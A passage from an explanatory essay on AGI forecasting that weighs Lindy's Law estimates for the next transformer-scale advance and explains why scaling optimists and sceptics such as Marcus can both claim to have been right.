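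The same formula also gives a one in four chance that an advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years, which is much less alarming. The result also depends on the milestone chosen. Alexander's own list includes reasoning training in 2024, and if that counts as the last big advance, the expected wait is only two years. Lindy's Law uses no information about AI except the date of the last milestone, so it's more an admission of ignorance than a forecast.

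AGI might also need several advances. If it needs two, and each has an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time is about 6%. The next advance as important as the transformer might not supply what is missing. For example, it could make models ten times cheaper but still unable to learn on the job.

Alexander expects more researchers, and eventually AI itself, to speed up discoveries. OpenAI thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, because its models went from weak to groundbreaking in mathematics so suddenly. But pretraining may advance more slowly than mathematics, because testing a new training method can take a large experiment, while a proof checker can test a proof with little compute. Alexander's main point still holds despite these objections. Needing a new paradigm doesn't tell us how long it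 will take to find one, so anyone who expects a long wait for that reason has to explain why the search will be slow.

### Both sides can say they were right

In 2022, Marcus argued that scaling would not lead to AGI and that researchers would need new architectures. Altman ridiculed the argument at the time. Marcus now says that scaling hasn't led to AGI, and that Hassabis, LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, are among those who have lost faith in scaling.

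The loss data gives him some support. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same pretraining loss. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, rather than from larger pretraining runs.

An optimist can conclude from the same history that progress did not require the new architecture Marcus asked for. The reasoning models were still transformers trained by gradient descent, and they improved when OpenAI gave them more computing power. Pretraining then started to improve again in 2026, with the fastest fall in loss on record.

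They can both claim to be right because the meaning of "current approaches" keeps changing. By 2023 the term included training on human ratings, by 2025 it also included long reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, and by 2026 agents with code tools and files of notes. Most of these were additions that someone had called necessary, and companies made each one part of the standard recipe.

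The same thing could easily happen with continual learning. Suppose in 2028 a company releases a model that updates some of its weights every night from the day's work. Optimists will say it is a large network trained by gradient descent, as they predicted, while sceptics will say it has the ability they had always said was missing. To find out who was right, they would have to agree now whether such a model counts as the current approach.
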